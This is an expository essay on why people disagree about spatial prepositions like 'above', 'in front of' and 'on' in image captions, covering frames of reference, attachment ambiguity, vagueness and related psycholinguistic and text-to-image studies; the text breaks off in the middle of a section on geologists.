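# How people interpret "above" and other spatial prepositions in image captions, and why they disagree

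## What a spatial caption states and what it leaves open

A spatial preposition is a word or short phrase, such as "above", "behind", "in" or "to the left of", that gives the location of one thing relative to another. English speakers rarely notice any difficulty with these words until they have to turn them into a picture or decide whether a picture matches them. Linguists and psychologists have worked on both problems since at least the early 1970s. The problems now also matter in practice, because text-to-image models produce pictures from written descriptions and somebody has to judge the results.

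Suppose the caption is "the fly is above the donkey" and the donkey is lying on its side, with its legs pointing left and its back to the right. One person draws the fly in the air over the side of the donkey that faces up. Another draws it close to the ground, just beyond the donkey's back, because that is where a fly above a standing donkey would be. A third draws it high in the sky and off to the right, higher than the donkey but not over any part of it.

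The caption comes from *Preferences among reference systems in the use of the spatial term above* (Carlson, 1991). Carlson put it under a drawing of a donkey rotated ninety degrees and asked students how acceptable it was. Across a set of objects rotated this way, the students much preferred a fly that was above the object relative to gravity. So people who choose the fly beyond the donkey's back are in the minority, but they are not misusing the word.

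### Located object and reference object

The fly is the located object, whose position the caption describes. The donkey is the reference object, from which a reader works out that position. *Spatial Prepositions and Functional Relations* (Coventry, 1992) lists "figure", "theme" and "trajector" as other names for the located object, and "ground", "landmark" and "anchor" for the reference object.

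Swapping the roles changes the picture. If the fly is above the donkey, then the donkey is not above the fly, at least as long as both statements use the same vertical. What does follow is the converse, with the opposite preposition:

above(A, B) ⇔ below(B, A)

Burigo, Coventry and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial Language and Converseness*, point out that this equivalence holds when the vertical comes from gravity or from an upright viewer, but can fail when it comes from the objects themselves. If an acrobat hangs upside down over an upright chair, the acrobat is above the chair by the chair's own axes. But the chair is beyond the acrobat's head, so by the acrobat's axes it is above the acrobat rather than below. In three experiments, people rated a caption as less acceptable when its converse failed in this way, even when the caption itself fitted the scene. People evidently attend to how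 the located object (here, the acrobat) is turned, which some earlier theorists had dismissed as irrelevant.

Speakers do not treat "the fly is above the donkey" and "the donkey is below the fly" as interchangeable, even when both are true of the same pictures. They tend to describe the location of small, movable things relative to large, fixed ones. Roth and Franconeri (2012), in *Asymmetric Coding of Categorical Spatial Relations in Both Language and Vision*, repeat the linguist Leonard Talmy's example that "the bike is to the left of the building" sounds natural, while "the building is to the right of the bike" sounds odd.

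Roth and Franconeri think seeing is lopsided in the same way. They asked 31 students questions such as "Is red left of green?" and then showed a red and a green circle, one a fraction of a second before the other. The students answered faster when the first circle to appear was the located object in the question. A second experiment found the same for "above" and "below". These are response times for two dots on a grey screen, so they have little bearing on what people would draw. But they suggest that a person checking a caption against a picture treats the two objects differently.

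### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

The drawings of the fly differ from one another for different reasons, and the reason matters to anyone who has to judge them.

"Above" can mean up from the ground, which puts the fly over the donkey's flank, or out from the donkey's top side, which puts the fly beyond its back. An expression like this, with two or more distinct meanings or structures, is ambiguous. People who disagree because of an ambiguity can both be entirely sure, since each has a clear picture in mind and finds the other's wrong. One further question, in this case "whose top do you mean?", usually resolves the disagreement.

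A philosopher might call "above" context-sensitive rather than ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) separates ambiguity from context sensitivity, where a word keeps one meaning but refers to different things on different occasions, as "I" does when different people use it. "Above" could mean "further up the vertical", with the context supplying the vertical. The person holding the pencil would still have two different places to put the fly.

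The artist who drew the fly far off to the right agrees with the first artist about which way is up. They disagree about how far sideways a fly can be and still count as above the donkey, and no fact about English settles this. This is vagueness, where one meaning has no sharp boundary. In *Encoding Spatial Relations from Natural Language*, Ramalho, Kočiský and colleagues (2018) raise the same problem for "behind", asking how far a person can move out from behind a tree before we stop describing them that way.

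Borderline cases of this sort divide people from one another and also from themselves. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* cites a 1978 study by McCloskey and Glucksberg in which people disagreed about whether an elevator is a vehicle and were inconsistent in their own answers. It also shows how such a pattern can arise, using the word "tall". Suppose that the height a man must exceed to count as tall is not fixed but varies, following a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The chance that a man of height *h* counts as tall is then

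P(tall) = Φ((*h* − 180) / 5)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 50% at 180 cm, 84% at 185 cm and about 2% at 170 cm. Replace height with the fly's sideways distance from the donkey, reverse the direction, and the same model produces a gradual loss of agreement with no point at which anyone has made a mistake. Asking "what do you mean by above?" won't help much here, because both parties mean the same thing.

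The Open Encyclopedia classes vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity, because one vague word stands in for many more precise ones. The Stanford entry in effect rejects this, because the two meanings of "bat" are definitely both meanings of the word, whereas the many ways of making "bald" precise are not definitely meanings of it. Keeping vagueness separate from ambiguity is more helpful for captions, because someone judging an ambiguous caption has separate readings to consider, while a vague one raises a question of degree.

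Finally, there is everything that the caption simply leaves out. How high is the fly? What colour is the donkey, and is it in a field or a stable? This is underspecification: the caption is silent on a detail that any picture must settle. "I am going to visit one of my sisters" has a perfectly clear meaning even though a listener can't tell which sister, and the Stanford entry uses that example to keep underspecification apart from ambiguity. (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, use the word more broadly, so that it covers ambiguity as well.)

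People fill most such gaps from what they know about the world, without noticing. Coyne, Sproat and Hirschberg, in *Spatial Relations in Text-to-Scene Conversion*, had to make this process explicit for WordsEye, a program that builds three-dimensional scenes from typed sentences. The program puts the mosquito in the air for "the mosquito is next to the horse", but puts the dog on the ground for "the dog is next to the horse". Since the preposition is the same, the program uses a record of which things are commonly airborne to decide where each one goes.

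Two drawings that differ only in details the caption leaves open are both correct. Disagreement starts when a judge mistakes a detail people usually assume for part of the caption, which is easy to do. In the Stanford entry's example, a diner who orders filet mignon and gets it raw will protest that this was not what the order meant, although raw meat would satisfy the same order at a butcher's counter. A judge might similarly object to a donkey drawn in bright purple.

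### Directions, contact and containment

Prepositions such as "above", "behind" and "to the left of" are projective, meaning that they give a direction from the reference object. Words such as "in", "on", "at" and "near" mainly convey containment, contact or closeness, and linguists often call them topological. A projective preposition needs a set of axes, which a topological one mostly does not. For example, the fly is in the donkey's ear whichever way the donkey is lying.

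Researchers do not fully agree on which prepositions are projective. According to Coventry, everyone includes "in front of", "behind", "to the left of" and "to the right of", but some dispute whether "above", "below", "over" and "under" belong. This is partly because gravity largely fixes the vertical, so the speaker's viewpoint may make no difference. For reading captions, "above" can still be grouped with the others because it gives a direction and depends on which way is taken as vertical.

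"In" and "on" have difficulties of their own. A textbook definition of "in" might run:

in(X, Y) if and only if X is located in the interior of Y

Coventry lists counterexamples to defining "in" as being inside an object's interior. Flowers are in a vase although most of their length sticks out of the top, and a light bulb is in a socket although hardly any of it is inside. A pear beneath an upturned bowl is within the bowl's interior, yet English speakers say it is under the bowl. Definitions of "on" that require contact also fail, since a dictionary at the top of a pile of books is still on the table.

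Coyne and colleagues distinguish about two dozen spatial relations that "on" and "in" can express. Their examples for "on" include a vase on a table, a postcard on a fridge, a fan on a ceiling and a man on a bus; for "in" they include a bird in a cage, a man in a photo and a pencil in a hand. Researchers disagree about whether these are many meanings or one very general meaning. One traditional test is to combine two uses in a single phrase and see whether it sounds like a joke. "The flowers and the crack are in the vase" does, which suggests two meanings, but Coventry finds other pairs harder to judge and doubts that anyone knows why the test works when it does.

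A person drawing a picture from a caption can usually work out what "in" and "on" mean from knowledge of the objects. Anyone who knows about cages and photographs will put the bird and the man in the right sort of place. Knowing about flies and donkeys helps less with "above", because the person still has to decide whose vertical to use.

### Rating, drawing and describing

Researchers can't observe an interpretation directly, so they infer it from what people do. Coventry, following the linguist Annette Herskovits, distinguishes decoding (working out what situation an expression conveys) from encoding (finding a suitable expression for a situation). Experiments use three main tasks, and Carlson used all of them.

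In a rating task, the researcher supplies both the sentence and the picture. In Carlson's first experiment, 292 students saw each picture on an overhead projector for thirty seconds and scored each sentence from 1 ("not at all acceptable") to 5 ("perfectly acceptable"). In a drawing or placing task, the researcher supplies the sentence and the reference object, and the participant adds the located object. In Carlson's fourth experiment, for example, people drew in the fly. In a describing task, such as Carlson's fifth experiment, the participant sees the finished scene and supplies the words.

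The results of these tasks need not match, because each one leaves a different choice to the participant. Someone drawing a fly makes one mark, presumably at the best spot they can think of, so we can't tell how many other spots they would have accepted. A rating task can pick up positions that nobody would draw. When Carlson placed the fly by the top side of a turned object, so that it was above only by the object's own axes, the average score was 1.76. Upright objects with the fly off to one side, where the caption was wrong by any axes, scored 1.60. A drawing task would probably have missed this gap, which was statistically reliable across students but not across pictures, so it is weak evidence that people recognised the reading based on the object's own axes at all.

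Someone describing a scene also has to choose between competing words. People might rate "above" as tolerable for a fly that is slightly higher than the donkey and far to its right, but hardly anyone would choose the word, because "to the right of" is better. The speaker may also be free to pick the reference object. Lipinski, Schneegans and colleagues (2011), in *A Neurobehavioral Model of Flexible Spatial Language Behaviors*, stress that this choice and the choice of preposition depend on each other. They cite experiments by Carlson and Hill in which people were more likely to use an inconspicuous reference object when it lined up better with a simple term such as "above".

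In 1995, William Hayward and Michael Tarr worried that free descriptions might reflect convention more than perception. They therefore ran a second experiment that used only "above", "below", "left" and "right" and asked for ratings from 1 to 7, according to the website CogSci Summaries.

The tasks sometimes produce similar results. Taylor and Tversky report in *Perspective in spatial descriptions* that people organised whole environments in much the same way whether they drew or described them, and attribute this to memory. Burigo and colleagues describe an earlier study in which both placing and describing took longer when the two objects faced different ways. A finding from one task should therefore not be generalised to all of them without checking for a mismatch.

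### From words to verdict

Two people can diverge at several points when judging whether a picture matches a caption. A reader has to work out the structure of the sentence, since a longer caption may leave it unclear which phrase the preposition goes with. The next four steps come from the psychologists Gordon Logan and Daniel Sadler, as summarized by Lipinski and colleagues: the reader links the words to the two objects, sets up axes on the reference object, places the region for "above" around it, and assesses how well the located object fits that region. What the objects are used for can change the fit. Someone drawing from the caption uses the region to decide where to put the located object, and has to invent every detail the caption omits. The person judging the drawing interprets the sentence independently, perhaps with different axes or a larger region, and must also decide how good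 a fit counts as a match. Lipinski and colleagues add that the steps need not happen strictly in order, and in open description they clearly do not.

The judge's standard can matter a good deal even for very simple scenes. Ramalho and colleagues generated images of two or three coloured shapes in a bare room, with captions generated from the same underlying data, so the captions were correct by construction. Human judges called only 66.39% of these pairs perfect matches. Including partial matches, they accepted 91.70% and rejected about one pair in twelve. The researchers suggest that some judges penalised captions for leaving out details such as the background colours, and that others had firm views on wording. When one object is behind another and slightly to the left, some people want "behind and left", some want plain "behind", and some consider the alternatives invalid. The researchers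 did not measure how much each habit contributed.

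## Which phrase the preposition attaches to

Before anyone can ask whether a bird is far enough over a box to be above it, they have to know which things each preposition connects. "The fly is above the donkey" leaves no doubt about this, but "a bird above a box on a table" does. The phrase "on a table" could describe the box or the bird. Linguists call this attachment ambiguity, because the doubt is about which earlier part of the sentence the phrase attaches to. Brackets make the two structures visible:

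a bird above [a box on a table]

[a bird above a box] on a table

Written as relations between things, they come to:

box on the table: above(bird, box) and on(box, table)

bird on the table: above(bird, box) and on(bird, table)

Most people would probably draw a box on a table with a bird hovering over it. That drawing fits only the structure in which the box is on the table, since the bird is in the air. In the other structure, the bird is on the tabletop and the box is lower down, for example on the floor underneath. The grammar allows this reading, though these words would be an odd way to describe that scene.

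Both structures require the bird to be above the box, so a picture fits both if the bird and the box are on the table and the bird is higher. An example is a flamingo ornament standing on the table with a small box between its feet. A judge doesn't need to work out which structure the artist meant, and two judges who parse the caption differently will still agree that it fits. They will disagree only when the picture fits one structure and not the other.

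### Counting the structures

Each added prepositional phrase has more places to attach. In *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity* (1982), Church and Patil calculated how quickly the number of possible structures grows. In their example, "Put the block in the box on the table" has two structures, and adding "in the kitchen" makes five.

The caption about the bird behaves in the same way. Add a third phrase to get "a bird above a box on a table beside a lamp". "Above a box" can only describe the bird. "On a table" can describe the bird or the box, and "beside a lamp" can describe the bird, the box or the table. That would give 2 × 3 = 6 combinations, but one of them is impossible. If "on a table" describes the bird, then "a bird above a box" is already a finished unit, and a later phrase can't reach inside it to describe the box. Five structures are left:

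| Structure | On the table | Beside the lamp | A picture that fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a bird above [a box on [a table beside a lamp]] | box | table | The bird hovers over a box on a table, and a floor lamp stands next to the table |
| a bird above [[a box on a table] beside a lamp] | box | box | The bird hovers over a box on a table, and a small lamp stands next to the box |
| [a bird above [a box on a table]] beside a lamp | box | bird | The bird hovers over a box on a table, next to a lamp hanging from the ceiling |
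| [a bird above a box] on [a table beside a lamp] | bird | table | The bird stands on a table with the box on the floor below, and a floor lamp stands next to the table |
| [[a bird above a box] on a table] beside a lamp | bird | bird | The bird stands on a table next to a small lamp, with the box on the floor below |

For *n* phrases after the noun, the number of structures is the *n*th Catalan number, from a series that mathematicians use to count ways of bracketing things:

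Catₙ = C(2*n*, *n*) − C(2*n*, *n* − 1)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. The first term counts every way to arrange *n* opening and *n* closing brackets in a row. The second term removes the arrangements in which some bracket closes before it opens. Two phrases give 6 − 4 = 2, three give 20 − 15 = 5, and four give 70 − 56 = 14.

Church and Patil compared the Catalan numbers with the output of a parser, a program that finds a sentence's grammatical structures. For sentences such as "It was the number of products of products of products", the parser returned exactly the Catalan number of structures, up to 4,862 for nine phrases.

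There may be far fewer distinguishable pictures than structures. If the third phrase were "in a kitchen" instead of "beside a lamp", it would hardly matter whether it described the table, the box or the bird, because in any ordinary scene all three would be in the kitchen if the table was. The five structures would then give only two kinds of picture. The number of prepositional phrases in a caption is therefore a poor guide to how much people will disagree about it. Relations such as "beside" and "above" cause more disagreement than "in a kitchen" because they can be true of the box and false of the table under it.

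### Listeners who can see the scene

Church and Patil note that constructions like these are very hard for most parsing programs but apparently not for people. One reason is that people can often see the scene, and they use it very quickly to interpret the sentence.

In *Integration of Visual and Linguistic Information in Spoken Language Comprehension*, Tanenhaus, Spivey-Knowlton and colleagues (1995) tracked the eyes of six people as they moved real objects around a table. The key instruction was "Put the apple on the towel in the box". Up to the word "towel", listeners can't tell whether the towel is where the apple should go or where it already is. They very strongly prefer to hear it as the destination, partly because "put" requires one. For comparison, the researchers also used "Put the apple that's on the towel in the box", in which the towel can't be the destination.

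One version of the scene contained an apple on a towel, an empty towel, a box and a pencil. When people heard the ambiguous instruction, they looked at the empty towel on 55% of trials, shortly after the word "towel", evidently because they took it for the destination. They never looked at the empty towel when the instruction included "that's".

The researchers then replaced the pencil with a second apple, which sat on a napkin. People now rarely looked at the empty towel, and no more often with the ambiguous instruction than with the clear one. With two apples in view, listeners couldn't tell from "the apple" alone which one to pick up, so they heard "on the towel" as specifying which apple was meant.

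This was evidence against an influential theory that the mind first builds a grammatical structure from the words alone and only then checks it against the situation. But it came from six people with three trials each per condition, and there was another possible explanation. People in the two-apple scene may also have briefly misunderstood the instruction, but the mistake may not have shown in their eye movements because they were looking back and forth between the apples.

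*Eye movements and spoken language comprehension* (Spivey, Tanenhaus and colleagues, 2002), the full report of the experiment, addresses this with a third scene, which had one apple on a towel and a separate group of three apples. People looked almost immediately at the single apple, so the other apples hardly competed for their attention. They still never looked at the empty towel after the ambiguous instruction. The proposed explanation is that "the apple" sounds wrong when there are four apples, so listeners expect further description and interpret "on the towel" as that description.

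The experimenter had read the instructions aloud and could have given the answer away by tone of voice, so a second experiment ruled this out. Spivey and colleagues recorded the version with "that's" and cut the word out to make the ambiguous one. Six new people heard the same recordings with different scenes. With one apple, they looked at the empty towel on 69% of trials. With more apples, the ambiguity again had no effect. The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact percentages, which are each based on 15 to 18 trials.

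Written context seems to help less. Spivey and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Britt in which people read sentences such as "John put the book on the Civil War on the table". Mentioning two books beforehand removed the difficulty with verbs like "drop", which don't need a destination, but not with "put".

Someone drawing from a caption has no scene to look at, and "a bird above a box on a table" has no verb that requires a destination, so we can't tell from these experiments which structure that person will choose. The choice presumably depends mostly on what they know about birds, boxes and tables.

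The judge does have a scene, the finished picture. If pictures guide parsing as quickly as the apples did, a judge who sees a bird standing on a table over a box on the floor may read the caption that way and never notice the alternative. This is an inference, since nobody in these experiments judged captions, but it suggests that some attachment ambiguities will go unnoticed.

### Ambiguous sentences paired with pictures

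Several collections pair each ambiguous sentence with a separate picture or clip for each reading. *Do You See What I Mean?* (Berzak, Barbu and colleagues, 2016) introduced one called LAVA, which has 1,679 short videos and 237 sentences, 213 with two readings and 24 with three. For "Sam approached the chair with a bag", some clips show Sam carrying the bag and others show the bag on the chair.

Berzak and colleagues tested whether a program could pick the reading that matched a video clip. The program turned each reading into a logical formula, tracked the people and objects in the video, and chose the formula that fitted best. It was right 75.36% of the time, where guessing would have given about half. They also point out a problem that matters for judging pictures. A description can suit a scene on the surface without showing that whoever produced it understood the scene, because the same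 words also suit a different scene.

*Is the Elephant Flying?* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) expands LAVA into 1,200 ambiguous prompts for text-to-image models and replaces the videos with 4,690 written interpretations. Only 74 prompts are mainly about where a prepositional phrase attaches. Others involve verbs (as in "looking at a cat wearing a top hat", where the hat could be on the cat or on whoever is looking at it), pronouns, or details the prompt leaves out.

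The researchers had a language model ask the user what they meant, added the answer to the prompt, and generated pictures from the result. Three people then judged whether each of 400 pictures matched the intended reading. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so people can evidently agree about a picture once they know which reading to look for. Adding the answer improved the pictures overall, but for prepositional phrases it sometimes made them worse.

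*LaViSA* (Lee, Inadumi and Yoshino, 2026) is a smaller successor with 700 sentences and 1,503 readings, each illustrated by an image model. Two people who had not helped to build the collection looked at the pictures and chose among the written readings. For prepositional phrases, they chose the intended reading 92.5% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also saw the ambiguous sentence, both scored 94.0%. So programs do about as well as people on this kind of ambiguity when they are given the picture and the written readings. The programs did much worse on sentences like "The lion eats the chicken. Also the cat." GPT-5.2 matched every picture correctly for only 37% of those.

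Much less is known about which readings people choose when they see only the words. *Visualizing Ambiguity* (2025) asked ten people to choose between two readings of each of ten structurally ambiguous prompts. The survey was very small, and two options may be too few. The paper gives two readings for its example, "I saw a man on a hill with a telescope", but the sentence has five structures by the Catalan count, because phrases can attach to the verb as well as to the nouns. When the researchers classified pictures that image models had made from the prompts, they needed a third category for pictures that mixed both readings.

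Such pictures seem to be common. In *CCG Diffusion*, Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026) generated five pictures for each of the 74 prepositional-phrase prompts in Mehrabi and colleagues' collection. They had GPT-6 Astra answer a yes-or-no question about each reading, such as whether the girl has the telescope and whether the boy has it. If every picture showed exactly one reading, half the answers would be yes. For the image model Sana, 64.1% were, so at least 28% of its pictures got a yes to both questions, like the flamingo on the table.

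Yamaki and colleagues also compared ways of getting the reading the user wants. Adding a sentence that states the intended reading raised Sana's score from 64.1% to 70.9%. Their own method, which scored 82.7%, rewrites the prompt so that it has only one possible structure, for example "It is the girl with a telescope that the boy looks at". It also steers the telescope towards the right person as the model generates the image. Nearly all the benefit came from the rewriting. Removing it lowered the score by 18 points, while removing the steering made no reliable difference.

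## Whether "above" follows the viewer, the object or gravity

To interpret "the fly is above the donkey", a reader has to decide which way is up. When the donkey is standing and the reader is upright, "up" is the same direction relative to gravity, the donkey and the reader, so nobody notices the decision. If the donkey is lying on its side, "up" could follow either gravity or the donkey's body. If the reader is also lying down, their own orientation may add a third direction.

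### Three frames of reference

Carlson gives the example of a homeowner who tells a mover, "Put the table to the left of the chair." The mover might go by the homeowner's left, the chair's own left side, or the left wall of the room. Each choice uses a different frame of reference, a set of axes that defines which direction counts as up, left or front. A viewer-centred frame takes its axes from the person looking, an object-centred frame from the reference object's own top, front and sides, and an environment-centred frame from the surroundings, which for "above" mainly means gravity.

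Psychologists in the 1970s and 1980s mostly called these frames deictic, intrinsic and extrinsic. Levinson (1996), in *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question*, called them relative, intrinsic and absolute, and many later researchers have used his terms.

| Frame | Older name | Name after Levinson | Where a fly "above the donkey" goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Viewer-centred | deictic | relative | Further in the direction of the top of the viewer's head |
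| Object-centred | intrinsic | intrinsic | Beyond the donkey's back |
| Environment-centred | extrinsic | absolute | Further from the ground |

The old and new names don't match exactly. In "the dog is in front of me", the speaker is both the viewer and the reference object. Taylor and Tversky explain that the newer scheme counts this as intrinsic, whereas the psycholinguist Willem Levelt had called such cases deictic. Shusterman and Li, in *A framework for work on frames of reference*, point out that the rival classifications draw on different bodies of experiments. Captions rarely mention "me", so this mismatch has little effect here, but it could distort comparisons between percentages from different decades.

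When the viewer and the donkey are both upright, all three frames of reference (the viewer's, the donkey's and gravity's) have the same "up", so the caption has only one reading. If the donkey is tipped over, its "up" turns with it, while the viewer's still matches gravity's. Most experiments tip the object but keep the viewer upright, so they cannot separate the viewer's frame from gravity's. Separating those two requires tipping the viewer as well.

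### Levelt, Garnham and the man lying down

When Carlson began, there were two competing rules for cases where the frames disagree. Levelt had proposed one in 1984 and the psychologist Alan Garnham the other in 1989. Carlson compares them using a drawing of Levelt's, where the question is which of three flies is above the head of a man called John. John is lying down with his head towards the right of the picture. The first fly is just beyond the top of his head, and the second is much further out in the same direction. The third is in the air over his head, on the side away from the ground.

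Levelt's principle of canonical orientation, as Carlson describes it, allows an object-centred "above" when the located object lies along the reference object's own top-to-bottom axis and the reference object is prominent enough to supply the axes. The first fly meets both conditions. The second is doubtful, because it is so far away that John's head no longer dominates its surroundings. Under Garnham's framework vertical constraint, gravity defines "above" because nobody on Earth can easily escape it, and the word cannot be used where it would conflict with the gravitational vertical.

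| Position of the fly | Levelt | Garnham |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just beyond the top of John's head | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Far beyond it, in the same direction | Doubtful | Not acceptable |
| In the air over his head | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The disagreement continues an older one about whether the direction comes from the reference object or from the word. George Miller and Philip Johnson-Laird argued in 1976 that a listener should use the reference object's own sides if it has any, and otherwise the speaker's viewpoint, which speakers typically signal with a phrase like "from my point of view". Ray Jackendoff argued in 1983 that a word such as "up" has a built-in direction, away from the Earth's surface.

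Levelt's rule is hard to test because he did not specify how close a fly must be to John's head for the head to supply the fly's axes. Researchers have drawn opposite predictions from the rule. Bohnemeyer and Tucker (2010), in *Topsy-turvy*, use Levelt's 1996 wording, which requires the reference object's vertical to match the vertical of the located object's "perceptual frame". They take that frame to be gravity in nearly every case. The rule then forbids an object-centred "above" for anything lying on its side, with an exception for the fly right next to John's head. So when people accept "the fly is above the donkey" for a fly beyond a fallen donkey's back, Carlson counts this as evidence for Levelt, and Bohnemeyer and Tucker count it against him. It is more useful to ask how often people accept that reading than which theorist it supports.

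### What the students accepted

In Carlson's first experiment the answer was "rarely". Four of the 292 students were excluded because they gave several answers to the same question. The other 288 rated 48 pictures on the five-point scale. In 32 of the pictures, the reference object was rotated ninety degrees. The fly was above the object relative to gravity in half of these, and beyond the object's top side in the other half. The remaining 16 pictures showed upright objects, with the fly above the object in half and off to the side in the rest. The drawings included a reason for the rotated objects' positions, such as a crane holding a car that pointed at the ground.

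The gravity-consistent pictures of rotated objects had an average rating of 4.51, and 239 of the 288 students gave them an average of 4 or higher. 269 students rated the object-consistent pictures below 3, the point labelled "moderately acceptable", and the other 19 (about 7%) found the object-centred reading at least moderately acceptable.

Carlson took this as evidence against a strong version of Levelt's principle, under which the two readings should have scored about equally. But the object-consistent pictures scored slightly higher than plainly wrong placements. Although this difference was not reliable across pictures, it persuaded Carlson that the students had not rejected the object-based reading outright, whereas Garnham's constraint requires them to.

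I think a different comparison in the same data is more telling, or at least harder to dismiss.

When the fly was above the object relative to gravity, the caption scored 4.86 for upright objects and 4.51 for rotated ones, a difference that held across students and pictures. If only gravity mattered, rotating the object should not have changed the score. However, people may give any picture of a donkey on its side a lower rating because it looks odd, and these ratings cannot rule that out.

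### Several frames at once

Response times offer a way around this problem. *Reference Frame Activation during Spatial Term Assignment* (Carlson-Radvansky and Irwin, 1994) tested two hypotheses. One was that people take the vertical from a single source, so the other possible verticals should not affect their answer. The other was that people have several reference frames active at once and have to choose among them or combine them. In three experiments, people judged whether sentences described pictures while the researchers varied the cues to which way was up. The results favoured the second hypothesis, with the active frames competing. According to Bohnemeyer and Tucker's summary of the data, people took longer to respond when the frames gave different directions for "above".

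This would explain why a reader who settles on the gravity-based reading can still be drawn to the other one. It also explains the lower scores for rotated objects without appealing to oddness, since the caption conflicted with the donkey's own axes.

In Carlson and Irwin's 1993 experiments, the object-centred reading played a larger role than the thesis ratings suggest. According to Bohnemeyer and Tucker, people used "above" in about 30% of the trials where only the object's own axes supported it. Gravity still had the most influence, and people used "above" more often when more frames supported it. The 30% figure comes from an experiment with people lying down, so it may not apply to someone sitting at a desk.

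### Tipping the viewer over

Researchers had people lie down in these experiments to separate the viewer's vertical from the direction of gravity. In the fifth experiment of the thesis, Carlson had people describe pictures while upright, with the head tilted, or with the whole body tilted. The sixth repeated the body tilt and added a questionnaire, because people lying down might mentally correct for their position, in which case the tilt would not have turned their viewer-centred frame. When the two directions differed, people preferred gravity. In the 1993 experiments, too, the viewer's axes had less influence than gravity or the object's axes.

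People can still describe where things are without gravity, though. Friederici and Levelt (1990), in *Spatial reference in weightlessness*, tested two astronauts before, during and after a 1985 Spacelab flight. Each looked into goggles that blocked out everything except a picture of a white ball and a black ball, and said where the white ball was relative to the black one. Most pictures also had a tree on either side, drawn at various angles and sometimes lying flat. On Earth, the astronauts' answers followed the vertical shared by gravity, body and head. In orbit, they used the axes of their own head and eyes, including in the first test, two hours after launch. They almost ignored the trees. In the first experiment, at most 8.3% of an astronaut's descriptions in any session fitted only the trees' vertical.

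Only two astronauts took part, but a third experiment had a larger group lie on their backs and look at pictures at right angles to gravity. Like the astronauts, they could generally use cues other than gravity. Anyone who reads a captioned picture on a phone lying flat on a table is in a similar position, because gravity pulls through the screen instead of toward its bottom edge.

"Gravity" in a picture has to mean something like the direction in which things in the scene would fall. This is usually toward the bottom edge. A photograph taken with a tilted camera is a harder case because the two directions differ. The trees didn't affect the astronauts' judgments, which suggests that a few tilted objects won't change what people count as up, but two trees on a black background are weak evidence about a whole landscape.

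### Why left, right, front and behind divide people more

People, donkeys and chairs are usually lined up with gravity, so their vertical directions usually match. Nothing similar lines up their horizontal directions. A chair can face any way and a viewer can stand anywhere around it, so the chair's left matches the viewer's only by chance. Carlson also cites the psychologist Herbert Clark's argument that the body's front and back are easy to tell apart, because of where the eyes are and which way people walk, while its left and right look much the same.

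In *The role of scene type and priming in the processing and selection*, Johannsen and De Ruiter (2013) played 50 German speakers sentences such as "The plant is in front of the chair", showed a picture after each one, and asked whether the sentence was an adequate description. When one object was vertically in line with the other, so that the frames of reference agreed, people accepted 99% of the sentences and took about three quarters of a second. When the chair faced sideways or the two frames otherwise conflicted, acceptance fell to between 48% and 78%, depending on the frame and the background, and people took more than a second to say yes. The study didn't test "above" with a fallen chair, but it shows that people rarely disagree about the vertical in an ordinary room.

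People can also disagree about "in front of" and "behind" when they all use the viewer's axes. Suppose a ball is described as in front of a box that has no front of its own. Some people treat the box as if it were facing them and place the ball on the near side, a pattern researchers call reflection. Others treat the box as if it were ahead of them in a queue, facing the same way they are, and place the ball on the far side, which is called translation. In both patterns, left and right are the same as the viewer's. In a third pattern, rotation, the front is on the near side but left and right are swapped, as they would be for a real person facing the viewer.

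Beller, Singmann and colleagues (2015), in *Turn around to have a look?*, measured how common these patterns are among speakers of German, American English, Mandarin Chinese and Tongan. 228 people looked at overhead sketches of objects in front of an observer and chose among eight descriptions, such as "behind and to the left of". The table below shows the share of answers that used a viewer-centred frame. Chinese and Tongan speakers are in one row because the best-fitting statistical model gave them the same values.

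| Speakers | Reflection | Translation | Rotation | Chance that two speakers disagree about "in front of" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 89% | 9% | 1% | 16% |
| American English | 73% | 25% | 1% | 38% |
| Mandarin Chinese and Tongan | 24% | 64% | 12% | 46% |

The last column is a calculation from the others. If a share *p* of answers puts the front on the far side, two independent answers conflict with probability

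2*p*(1 − *p*)

For American English, the chance that two people disagree is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 38%. That is high for a scene with only a ball and a box, especially among people who share a native language and are mostly at the same university. Hardly any German or American answers swapped left and right, so disagreement about left and right in those languages must come mainly from reference objects with sides of their own, or from other people's viewpoints.

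When the reference object did have a front, Beller and colleagues estimate that 2% of German answers used the object's axes, compared with 11% of American answers and 27% of Chinese and Tongan ones. Johannsen and De Ruiter's German speakers accepted the object-centred reading more than half the time, but they were only asked whether a sentence was acceptable. Beller and colleagues' questionnaire told people to take the viewpoint of the observer in the sketch and let them choose only one description. People can evidently accept a reading that they would hardly ever choose under those instructions.

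### Languages and professions

The preference for gravity also varies between languages. Bohnemeyer and Tucker had pairs of people play a matching game with 48 photographs of a ball and a chair. One partner described a photograph so that the other could find it. Five pairs spoke Yucatec Maya, and five were students in Buffalo, New York, most of them native English speakers. For ten photographs in which the chair was tipped over or upside down, the Yucatec speakers used the chair's own axes nine times as often as the students did, and more often than they used gravity. The students used the chair's vertical axis rather than gravity only twice, both times for the same photograph.

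Bohnemeyer and Tucker trace this difference to vocabulary. Yucatec words for vertical relations also name parts of things. The word for "under" refers primarily to an object's underside, and a chair's underside is still its underside after the chair falls over. One of them recalls a Yucatec sentence about a truck after an accident, which said in effect that the truck's "under" was on top. The samples are small, but the difference is large and the explanation fits it well. The explanation also suggests that translating a caption can change which pictures match it.

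Training may have a similar effect within one language. Geologists learn that a layer of rock has a top and a bottom even after the ground has tilted or folded it. In *Seeing Like a Geologist*, Kreager and LaDue (2020) surveyed people at a geology conference. They showed them a picture of a donkey on a hill with two flies, one above it by gravity and the other straight out from its back, and asked them to "Circle the fly above the donkey." In a matching question about tilted rock, respondents chose whether a hiker or a tree was above the limestone layer.

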